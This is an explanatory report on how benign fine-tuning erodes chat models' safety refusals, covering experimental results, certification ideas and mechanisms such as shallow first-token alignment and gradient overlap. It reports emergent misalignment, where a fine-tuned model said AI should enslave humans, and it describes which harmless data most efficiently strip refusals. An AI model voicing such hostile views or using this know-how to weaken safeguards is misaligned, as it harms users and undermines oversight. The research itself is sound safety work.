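# Keeping safety behaviour intact when foundation models are fine-tuned: what tests show and what proofs could add

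## What fine-tuning changes and what would count as a guarantee

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a very broad collection of data and other people then adapt to their own purposes. The best-known foundation models write text. Before releasing one, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, and this trained-in conduct is the model's safety behaviour. People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to make it better at a particular job. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Researchers call this unintended change alignment drift. Experiments can measure how large the drift tends to be, but what would count as a guarantee against it depends on which of several claims people have in mind when they call an updated model safe.

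### How training changes a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A small chat model has a few billion of them. The network turns the input text into numbers, combines these with the weights layer by layer, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The same weights produce refusals, recipes and poems. The model contains no separate list of forbidden topics that later training could leave unchanged.

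Developers set a model's weights in stages. *ChatDoctor*, a 2023 project that built a medical chatbot, describes the usual order. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in web-scale text, then fine-tune it on instructions so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. They then add safety training. In the simplest version, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to make a bomb, paired with the answer "I cannot help with that."

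Every stage works by the same small move, repeated many times. The trainer picks a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens in the examples. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The gradient then gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. One gradient step moves every weight the other way:

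new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

or, in symbols, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together, α for the step size and L for the loss. If a weight stands at 0.5000, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.0001, its new value is 0.4998. Real training runs add refinements that rescale the step for each weight, but the gradient still steers them.

Each point in weight space is one complete setting of a model's weights, so a model with eight billion weights is a point in a space of eight billion dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the model along a path from its released weights to another point, which may or may not be nearby. The loss that guides this path is computed only on the new examples. If those examples include no harmful requests, the loss does not measure whether the model still refuses them.

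Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

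Although LoRA trains few parameters, merging BA into W can change every entry of W, because the two matrices have the same shape. Developers also use LoRA for safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse too much, uses ordinary LoRA fine-tuning for its safety training, with three or four passes over the data. Mechanically, the training that teaches a model to refuse is then the same operation as the later fine-tuning, on different examples.

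### A hospital and its chat model

Suppose a hospital downloads an open chat model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and fine-tunes it on past consultations to help with messages from patients. The original model refuses to explain how to kill a relative with insulin and leave no trace, or how to forge a prescription for opioids, and the hospital wants to keep those refusals. This is benign fine-tuning, because the data contain nothing harmful and the staff mean no harm.

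Most of the example is realistic. Patient data are confidential, so hospitals often have to develop models on their own premises, and *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction* (2025), a study of radiology reports, gives this as a reason for choosing open models. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on 499,286 pairs of patient messages and replies. This took five days on four graphics processors. Four primary care physicians then rated the model's replies to ten patient questions for empathy, responsiveness, accuracy and usefulness. These are sensible criteria for a drafting tool, but they would not show whether the model had stopped refusing requests it should refuse. The team began with a pretrained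 model rather than a finished chat model, so the model had less safety behaviour to lose. Ruhland, Bahcivan and colleagues (2026), in *MedChat*, come closer to the imagined hospital. They fine-tuned an open chat model with eight billion weights to take patients' histories on local hardware, though they used machine-written dialogues instead of real ones. Such projects train a tiny share of a model's weights, about 0.36 percent in *DocTalk* (2026), which adapted six open models to clinical questions with LoRA.

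### Three questions about the updated model

After fine-tuning, someone on the hospital's safety committee will ask whether the model still refuses harmful requests. This question can mean at least three things.

To test whether a fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests, a team sends it, say, 500 of them and counts how many it answers. The share it answers is the harmful-response rate. This is a black-box evaluation because the testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights. The result shows whether the model passed these tests, but it covers only those 500 requests. Even for those, a model that picks its tokens partly at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so a careful team sends each request several times.

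*How often will it fail on requests like these?* Patients will send requests that are not among the 500 in the test, and the committee presumably cares about those. In 2026 *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, made the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and warned that evaluators often report one number without settling which of the two they mean. Going from the sample to the population takes a statistical bound. Suppose the model refused all 500 requests. If its true failure rate were above 0.6 percent, it would do that less than one time in twenty, so the team can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher. At 10,000 harmful requests a year, a rate of 0.6 percent could still mean 60 harmful answers.

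The bound also assumes that the test requests were drawn independently from the same population as the real ones. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request until one version works violates that assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars. A million miles without an intervention supports a claim about the failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

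The committee's question *Will every permitted update keep the behaviour?* is about models that do not exist yet. The hospital may fine-tune again next month on new consultations, but any test of today's model, however long, examines only one point in weight space. An answer has to cover every point that the permitted updates could reach. Nobody can test them all one by one, so the answer has to come from a proof, called a certificate.

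Much depends on what "permitted" means, and researchers define it differently. Bakman and colleagues fix the dataset and require the updated model to avoid every forbidden answer after a single gradient step of any size on it. They regard this as a bare minimum, because a model that fails after one step is unlikely to stay safe over thousands. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) let the dataset vary instead. They call an updating procedure safe if the model stays within a stated limit whatever dataset is used. This includes an empty dataset, so the original model must already be within the limit. If it is, a procedure that never changes the model also counts as safe, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't show whether the model has learned its new task.

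People do real damage when they present the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence that AI regulation requires, calls a safety claim "fragile" when, among other things, the structure of the evidence does not support the step from what the evaluators observed to what they assert. A hospital that promises lasting refusals based on 500 tests is making a fragile claim, even if the promise comes true.

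Testing is still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that experiments alone cannot provide the assurance that highly capable systems need, and their 0-to-10 scale of verification methods puts ad hoc testing at 1 and a proven upper limit on the probability of failure at 9. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) is more balanced. It distinguishes worst-case guarantees from probabilistic ones and warns that sampling-based methods may miss rare events, but still describes testing as crucial for critical systems. For the hospital, a failed test is in one respect more useful than any bound, because it gives staff an actual harmful answer to examine.

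The obvious alternative to a certificate is to repeat all the tests after every update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say this is often impractical because of the computing it requires, the delay, and the need for data that the people doing the update cannot get. Missing data may be the biggest problem for the hospital, since the model's developer may never have published the requests it used for its own safety tests. Delay matters most when the update is meant to fix a flaw and the flawed model stays in use while the tests run. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow manufacturers to plan updates ahead of time, but only if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

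### Specification, certificate and soundness

A proof needs a specification, which is a precise, checkable statement of the behaviour that must be preserved. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes specifications in the form "for any input x that meets this condition, the network produces an output that meets that one." One of his examples is for a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the score the network gives to doing nothing must stay below 1,500. A single input that meets the condition but whose output breaks the requirement is a counterexample, and it refutes the specification.

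The hospital's wish is much harder to write down. "For any harmful request, the model refuses" has the right form, but somebody still has to define a harmful request and a refusal. Bakman and colleagues use a set of forbidden pairs, each a request and an answer the model must never give to it. The set may be infinite, and could pair the bomb question with every answer that contains usable instructions. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a score, with lower values for better behaviour, and require its average to stay below a limit. A limit of 1 percent on the average permits one harmful answer in a hundred, whereas the forbidden pairs permit none.

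Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult with a chatbot. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specification is harder than verification. Nobody can list everything they want from a network, so they have to choose some properties to prove and leave others unproved. The hospital might have a guarantee that its model refuses requests about poisons, but no guarantee about its honesty.

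A certificate is a proof that a specification holds for every case in a stated set, possibly with a stated probability of error. It has three parts: the property, the set of cases it covers, and the assumptions. In another of Albarghouthi's examples, a network labels images. The property is that the label stays the same, and the cases are all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The assumptions are easy to overlook. One is that the computer does exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network with a valid proof in exact arithmetic may fail when its calculations are rounded.

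For the hospital, the property might be that the model answers at most 1 percent of harmful requests. The cases might be all the weight settings in some region around the released model. If the proof succeeds, that region is a certified region. The assumptions would include that the requests used in the proof resemble those people will send, and that the hospital keeps its weights inside the region. Changing any of these three parts produces a different certificate. A proof about small changes to the input, like the one for the photograph, doesn't cover changes to the hospital's weights.

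A proof method is sound if it never certifies something false, though it may still fail to certify something true. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a sound method never passes a network that can fail, while a complete method never raises a false alarm about a network that cannot. Achieving both takes a lot of computation. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) reports that researchers had applied complete methods, which are exhaustive, only to networks with a particularly simple internal structure, whereas incomplete methods could handle larger networks and most common designs. These incomplete methods are still sound, so anything they prove is guaranteed to hold.

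Soundness usually comes from erring on the safe side. Suppose the worst failure rate anywhere in the hospital's region is 0.8 percent. A sound method computes a figure at least that high. A figure of 0.9 percent would certify that the hospital's 1 percent limit is met, but a figure of 4 percent would not, even though the specification is true. An unsound method could produce 0.9 percent when the true rate is 3 percent, even if the algebra is correct. For example, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a region computed from a single test example, without correcting for the small sample, may be large and its guarantee trivial.

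A sound method can greatly overestimate the range of a network's outputs, as it does for a toy network that Albarghouthi uses. The network takes a number x, computes −x, and adds the two, so its output is always zero. Interval arithmetic, which can cover infinitely many inputs at once with little computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. For x between 0 and 1, it finds that −x lies between −1 and 0. Because it doesn't track the link between the two numbers, it concludes only that their sum lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to show that the output stays below one half. If the hospital's attempt at a certificate fails in this way, the hospital has learned nothing about its model, because the refusals may be fully intact and the method too coarse to prove it.

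## How safety behaviour changes after ordinary fine-tuning

In most published experiments, chat models refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Some models keep their refusals, others lose most of them, and a few become slightly safer. These results show how badly the hospital's model could drift and which checks would miss it, but the hospital couldn't use them to find out how much its own model had drifted.

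### The 2023 measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show the effect in a leading model of the time. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass over ordinary instruction data. The datasets included Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 machine-written instructions with answers, and Dolly, about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images.

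To test the models, Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policy prohibits. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmful-response rate counts only answers that scored 5. The researchers used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) before and after fine-tuning, because changing the prompt can by itself alter refusals.

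After training on Alpaca, Llama's rate of fully harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent (1 of 330) to 16.1 percent (53 of 330). GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent on the same data. The increases were slightly smaller with Dolly, from 0.6 to 12.1 percent for Llama and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on LLaVA-Instruct raised Llama's rate from zero to 18.8 percent. When Qi and colleagues trained the same models on deliberately harmful examples, both reached 80 percent or more, so the harmless datasets had weakened the models' refusals but not come close to removing them.

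The damage was uneven across the 11 categories. Both models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests, and this held for every harmless dataset. Forging an opioid prescription is a kind of fraud, so the hospital's model might stop refusing to help with it earlier than with some other requests. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered some categories better than others, but they did not have the data to check.

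### A hundred harmless examples

Both of those models are now old, and their developers have since put much more work into safety training, but the problem remains. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on as few as 100 Alpaca examples. They measured harmful responses on HEx-PHI, a benchmark also from Qi and colleagues, and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The table gives their results in percent, averaged over two runs.

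| Model and training method | Harmful responses: before | after 100 examples | after 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | after 100 examples | after 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

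The first row, which looks the most alarming, is also the easiest to dismiss, because Llama lost nearly all its other abilities along with its refusals. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, it scored barely above the 25 percent or so that a model would get by guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. No hospital would deploy a model in that state. Even fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's score by almost 14 points.

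Qwen gives clearer evidence that safety can decline without a large loss of general capability. Training all its weights on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by less than five points but raised its harmful-response rate from 7.3 to 63.6 percent. The choice of dataset didn't explain the increase either, since training the same model on 100 examples from Dolly raised the rate to 73.6 percent.

The LoRA rows are closer to what a hospital would do. With 100 examples, both models answered slightly fewer harmful requests than before fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, Llama answered 44.8 percent of them and lost only about three points on MMLU, while Qwen hardly changed. If the hospital had first tried LoRA on a small batch of consultations and found the refusals intact, it would have been roughly right to expect the same of Qwen after training on the full set, but wrong about Llama.

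Guo and colleagues also tested whether strengthening refusals before fine-tuning would help. They gave Llama and Qwen extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, after which none of the models answered any of the harmful requests in the benchmark. They then trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples. The Llama version given 256 safety examples now answered 85.7 percent of the harmful requests, more than Llama without the extra training. The version given about 10,000 answered 59.6 percent, so the larger amount helped somewhat. Neither amount helped Qwen.

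To test whether any recently trained skill is this fragile, Guo and colleagues trained the same models on science questions and then on the 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9 to 77.4 percent and Qwen's from 96.1 to 91.4 percent. These losses are far smaller than the rise in harmful answers. The comparison is imperfect because exam scores and refusal rates are on different scales, but it suggests that refusals are unusually easy to disturb.

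The 100 examples did more damage than the tens of thousands in the 2023 experiments partly because the models and judges were different. The training was also more forceful. Guo and colleagues went over every example five times and used a larger step size than Qi and colleagues had in their main runs. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger steps tend to produce more harmful answers. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much an update changes a model.

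### A clinical assistant and other specialised models

Alpaca and Dolly are general-purpose datasets, whereas a hospital would train on one kind of conversation. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing alignment drift. In a case study very close to the hospital's project, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open chat model, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors.

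Fine-tuning reduced the model's refusal rate from 87.0 to 57.5 percent on requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 96.0 to 81.5 percent on AdvBench, a similar set. Accuracy on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 percent. Staff who checked only the medical answers would not have noticed that the assistant had begun to explain how to make illegal drugs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that they are deploying a model with reduced safety, and this case makes that plausible.

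Some of the 29.5-point fall in refusals may come from confused replies rather than harmful help. When Seth and colleagues asked the assistant how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. Such replies are still a fault in a clinical tool, and the best repair the researchers tried restored only about half of the lost refusals.

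Seth and colleagues trained four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using one pass of LoRA each time. They averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks. The table gives this average before fine-tuning and its change in percentage points afterwards.

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
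| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuning on maths did little harm to any model, while Dolly harmed all of them. Fine-tuning on code barely lowered one model's refusal rate but cut another's from 78.1 percent to 13.6 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a drop of more than 64 points is hard to attribute to chance. A developer can't predict how many refusals a model will lose from the subject of the data alone, and results for someone else's model don't help much either.

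The averages also hide disagreements between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 percent of HarmBench requests but only 22.1 percent of AdvBench requests. The clinical assistant, built on the smaller Llama, did better on AdvBench than on HarmBench. A hospital that used only one of these benchmarks for its safety check could have got a reassuring or an alarming result depending on which it chose.

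Harm can also be specific to an industry. In their second case study, Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell from 91.5 to 87.5 percent, a drop many teams would accept. They also tried prompts designed to draw the model into unfair lending, which it handled badly even before fine-tuning. Its refusal rate for these fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of responses that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. These percentages would fit a test of 24 prompts. If that was the number, refusals fell from two to none, and the rise in biased justifications from 16 to 23 is the stronger evidence.

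Customer service data can have a similar effect. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained open chat models with up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support, then tested refusals with SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. On average, the original models strongly refused 42.6 percent of the requests, and the fine-tuned models strongly refused less than 10 percent. The drop was largest when the training messages still contained personal information. This result gives hospitals a safety reason, in addition to privacy, to remove names and addresses from their training data.

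Fine-tuning can also weaken guard models, the separate models that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning three guard models on Alpaca raised the overall share of successful attacks from 9.2 to 17.1 percent. The increase was 13 percentage points on AdvBench and about three on HarmBench. The hospital would have to treat adapting its guard model to medical language as another update that could weaken safety.

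### Models that improve on one test and worsen on another

Results so far mostly show safety getting worse after fine-tuning, but the largest study found changes in both directions. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes. The researchers also adapted open models themselves so that they could compare each with its original. They used both general safety benchmarks and ones specific to medicine and law. The changes were large, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others, so the results don't support treating safety as one quantity that fine-tuning uses up.

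This matters more for the hospital than any single average. If a model gets better at refusing requests for weapons but worse at refusing to give dangerous dosing advice, someone has to decide which behaviour counts before anyone can say whether the model is safer. Anyone who writes a specification has to make the same choice. Khan and colleagues criticise governance that relies on tests of the original model, and want developers to test again after fine-tuning, in the setting where people will use the model.

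*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) similarly finds that harmless fine-tuning can either improve or degrade safety, depending on the benchmark and the judge. More passes over the data generally improved both task performance and safety, the opposite of what one would expect if each extra step weakened refusals. Some of the apparent changes in safety came from models that struggled to write coherent text after training on yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

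Fine-tuning doesn't always affect honesty and bias the way it affects refusals, and researchers have measured them less often. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to choose training data that limits side effects, covers four combinations of task and side effect. The monitored behaviour got worse in three and improved in the fourth. Training on programming examples improved the models' Python but increased stereotype bias. Training for a medical exam, with every standard method of choosing the data, raised the exam score but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The medical result should concern hospitals, because patients are far more likely to ask about a popular health myth than to make a harmful request, such as one about untraceable insulin.

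*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. It compared 14 medical models with the general models they were built from, using 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as giving one patient the medicine labelled for another. This doesn't show that medical training does no harm. In the wider test, the median open model violated medical ethics on 72.8 percent of the instructions, so there was often little safety behaviour to lose.

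### When narrow training changes answers to harmless questions

Besides weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original model gave no such answers.

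Betley and colleagues made two comparisons that help to separate this effect from ordinary loss of refusals. In the first, they trained another model to go along with harmful requests. Compared with that model, the one trained on insecure code was far more likely to produce hostile or deceptive answers unprompted, but it still refused most direct requests for harm. In the second, they kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user wanted the flawed code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. What the model learned seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant giving them.

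This isn't benign fine-tuning in the strict sense, because the code was harmful to the people who received it. The line is less clear in practice, since past consultations may include careless or wrong advice and no one at the hospital will have read all of them. The coding experiment can't show whether a small share of bad medical answers would have a comparable effect.

The hospital's test of 500 harmful requests could miss this change completely, because the change appears when patients ask about something else. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* offers a useful method. Besides harmful requests, it tested its booking-support models on philosophical questions taken from work on emergent misalignment, to see how they behaved outside their domain.

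Some training data fall between these cases. Mackey-Laws (2026), in *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, reports that researchers led from UNSW in Australia fine-tuned models on text in the style of drunk people. The models became more likely to leak secrets and to answer harmful questions. In both cases the models fail to withhold what a user asks for, so these failures look more like lost refusals than like the hostile answers in the coding experiment.

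### Which models and updates the figures cover

Most of these results come from small open models. Guo and colleagues used models with seven and eight billion weights, and the models in the SafeTune comparisons had between three and eight billion. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, is the main exception among the results on lost refusals. Guo and colleagues say it is an open question whether much larger models are as fragile. This lack of evidence matters a good deal to a company that lets customers fine-tune its best model through an online service, but it may not matter much to the hospital, which would probably run a small model on its own machines.

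The samples also don't give the share of all fine-tuned models that have become less safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from a census of models with one to two billion weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and used a varied set picked by hand. The selection favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had intentionally removed refusals. That makes sense for testing a safety patch, but an average over such a set would overstate the drift caused by ordinary fine-tuning. Public samples also leave out models that organisations train on private data and never release, as a hospital would.

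Another limit is that Guo and colleagues worked mainly in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports tests of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained on harmless data in nine languages. The effect on safety depended heavily on both the training language and the test language. In some settings, the models complied with harmful prompts four times as often as before, and their general ability did not predict where this would happen. A hospital with Spanish-speaking patients would need to test its model in Spanish even if all of its training data were in English.

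Qi, Guo, Seth and their colleagues all fine-tuned models to reproduce example answers. Developers also update models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The hand-picked Hugging Face sample includes models trained this way, but it mixes them with many other kinds of fine-tune, so the effect of reinforcement learning can't be separated out. Reinforcement learning may weaken safety behaviour more or less than training on examples does, because it uses a different training signal and can reward answers that no one wrote in advance.

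## Why training on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, even though the data contain no instruction to stop refusing and a simple geometric estimate suggests that refusals should hardly change. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: safety training that changes little beyond the first words of an answer, harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones, similarity between the new data and the original safety data, and curvature that bends the path of fine-tuning. These explanations are partly compatible, but none yet lets a developer predict how much an update will weaken safety behaviour.

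### Why a random update should do little harm

Suppose that safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. A direction specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others, such as one weight rising by 2 for every 1 that another falls. Only moving the weights along one of these sensitive directions changes the model's refusals.

Let n be the number of weights and d the number of sensitive directions. If an update points in a completely random direction, the share of its squared length that lies along the sensitive directions is d/n on average, because the squared length is the sum of n squared components that are equal on average. For a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, the share is one in 8 million. The square root of that share is about 0.00035, so an update of length 1 moves the model only about that far along the sensitive directions.

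In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this estimate but argue that real fine-tuning violates it. One weak point is the size of d. They cite experiments in which researchers destroyed a model's safety behaviour by deleting a particular 3 percent of its weights. If 3 percent of all directions were sensitive, a random update of length 1 would move the model about 0.17 along them, which is no longer negligible.

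The larger problem is that fine-tuning updates aren't random. Each update follows the gradient of particular examples, and the model processes those examples with the same layers that produce refusals. An explanation has to show why these updates so often weaken safety.

### Safety training that mostly affects the first tokens

Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1 percent of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1 percent. Those opening words were enough because the pretrained model had already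 learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

Safety training can therefore succeed by changing the first few tokens and little else. To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with the pretrained model at each token of harmful answers, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The models differed much more on the first few tokens than on later ones. The usual training doesn't correct this, because people who write example refusals never begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal.

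Harmless data can disturb these first tokens too. Chat models learn to give very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" in ordinary answers, while task data usually start with the answer itself. If the hospital's replies begin "Take the tablets with food" and the model gives "Take" a probability of one in a thousand, that single token adds about 6.9 to the loss. The first gradient steps are then large, and they change the model's probabilities at the same positions where refusals begin.

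Qi and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the timing in their experiments supports it. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5 to 22.1 percent in the first 10 gradient steps and reached only 25.5 percent after more than 600. On a database task, the rate rose from 1.5 to 13.6 percent in 10 steps and ended at 14.9 percent. In a related comparison, they raised the step size gradually over the first 10 steps instead of starting at full size. The summarising model's final rate was then 3.8 percent instead of 23.4 percent, and the model learned its task just as well.

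In the same experiments, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a Google chat model whose refusals are just as formulaic, barely changed after training on the same harmless tasks. Stock openings alone therefore don't determine the damage. Gemma's step size was a quarter of Llama's, which may have prevented the large early updates.

More recent work builds on this explanation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the effect of current safety training as concentrated in the first few output tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) focuses on particular tokens instead of positions, and picks the 50 whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base model.

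If fine-tuning mainly disturbs the opening of an answer, the rest of the safety behaviour should be easy to recover. Guo and colleagues found that it was in one of their Llama models, which answered 59.6 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Making its answers begin with a refusal phrase cut this to 2.1 percent without changing the weights. For a version with much less safety training, the rate fell only from 85.7 to 34.9 percent, so that version had lost more than the opening words.

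Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the model chooses its first token. This restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. The final layer's state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred. The result therefore gives little support to their claim that the final layer causes the failure.

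A model can also unlearn refusals more directly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Offset Learning* that when a model learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, it can start answering harmful ones too.

### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in their gradients

Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, explain this through the overlap between gradients. Let z be a harmless training example and z′ a harmful request paired with an answer that complies. After one gradient step on z with step size α, the loss on z′ falls by approximately

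α × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ℓ is the loss on one example and the dot multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the sum is positive, and learning the harmless example makes the harmful answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the step has no effect on z′ to this accuracy.

Luxi He and colleagues scored harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful answers, minus how closely they matched those of refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, its harmful-response rate rose from zero to 66.5 percent. With 100 random examples, it rose to 13.0 percent. Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or arithmetic. Reformatting the answers in a random set as lists raised the rate from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. A list begins with "1."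 rather than a stock phrase, so part of this effect may come from the first tokens.

They also measured the overlap as a cosine, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine with harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school maths problems and about −0.04 for random examples. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 in size, so these overlaps are hundreds to thousands of times larger than chance would produce. This is good evidence against treating fine-tuning as a random update.

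The same measurements show that the overlap at the start of training doesn't predict the damage. Random examples had a negative cosine, so they should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, but they raised the harmful-response rate to 13.0 percent. The maths problems had a fifth of the lists' overlap but led to about the same rate, 41.0 percent compared with 39.4 percent for the lists.

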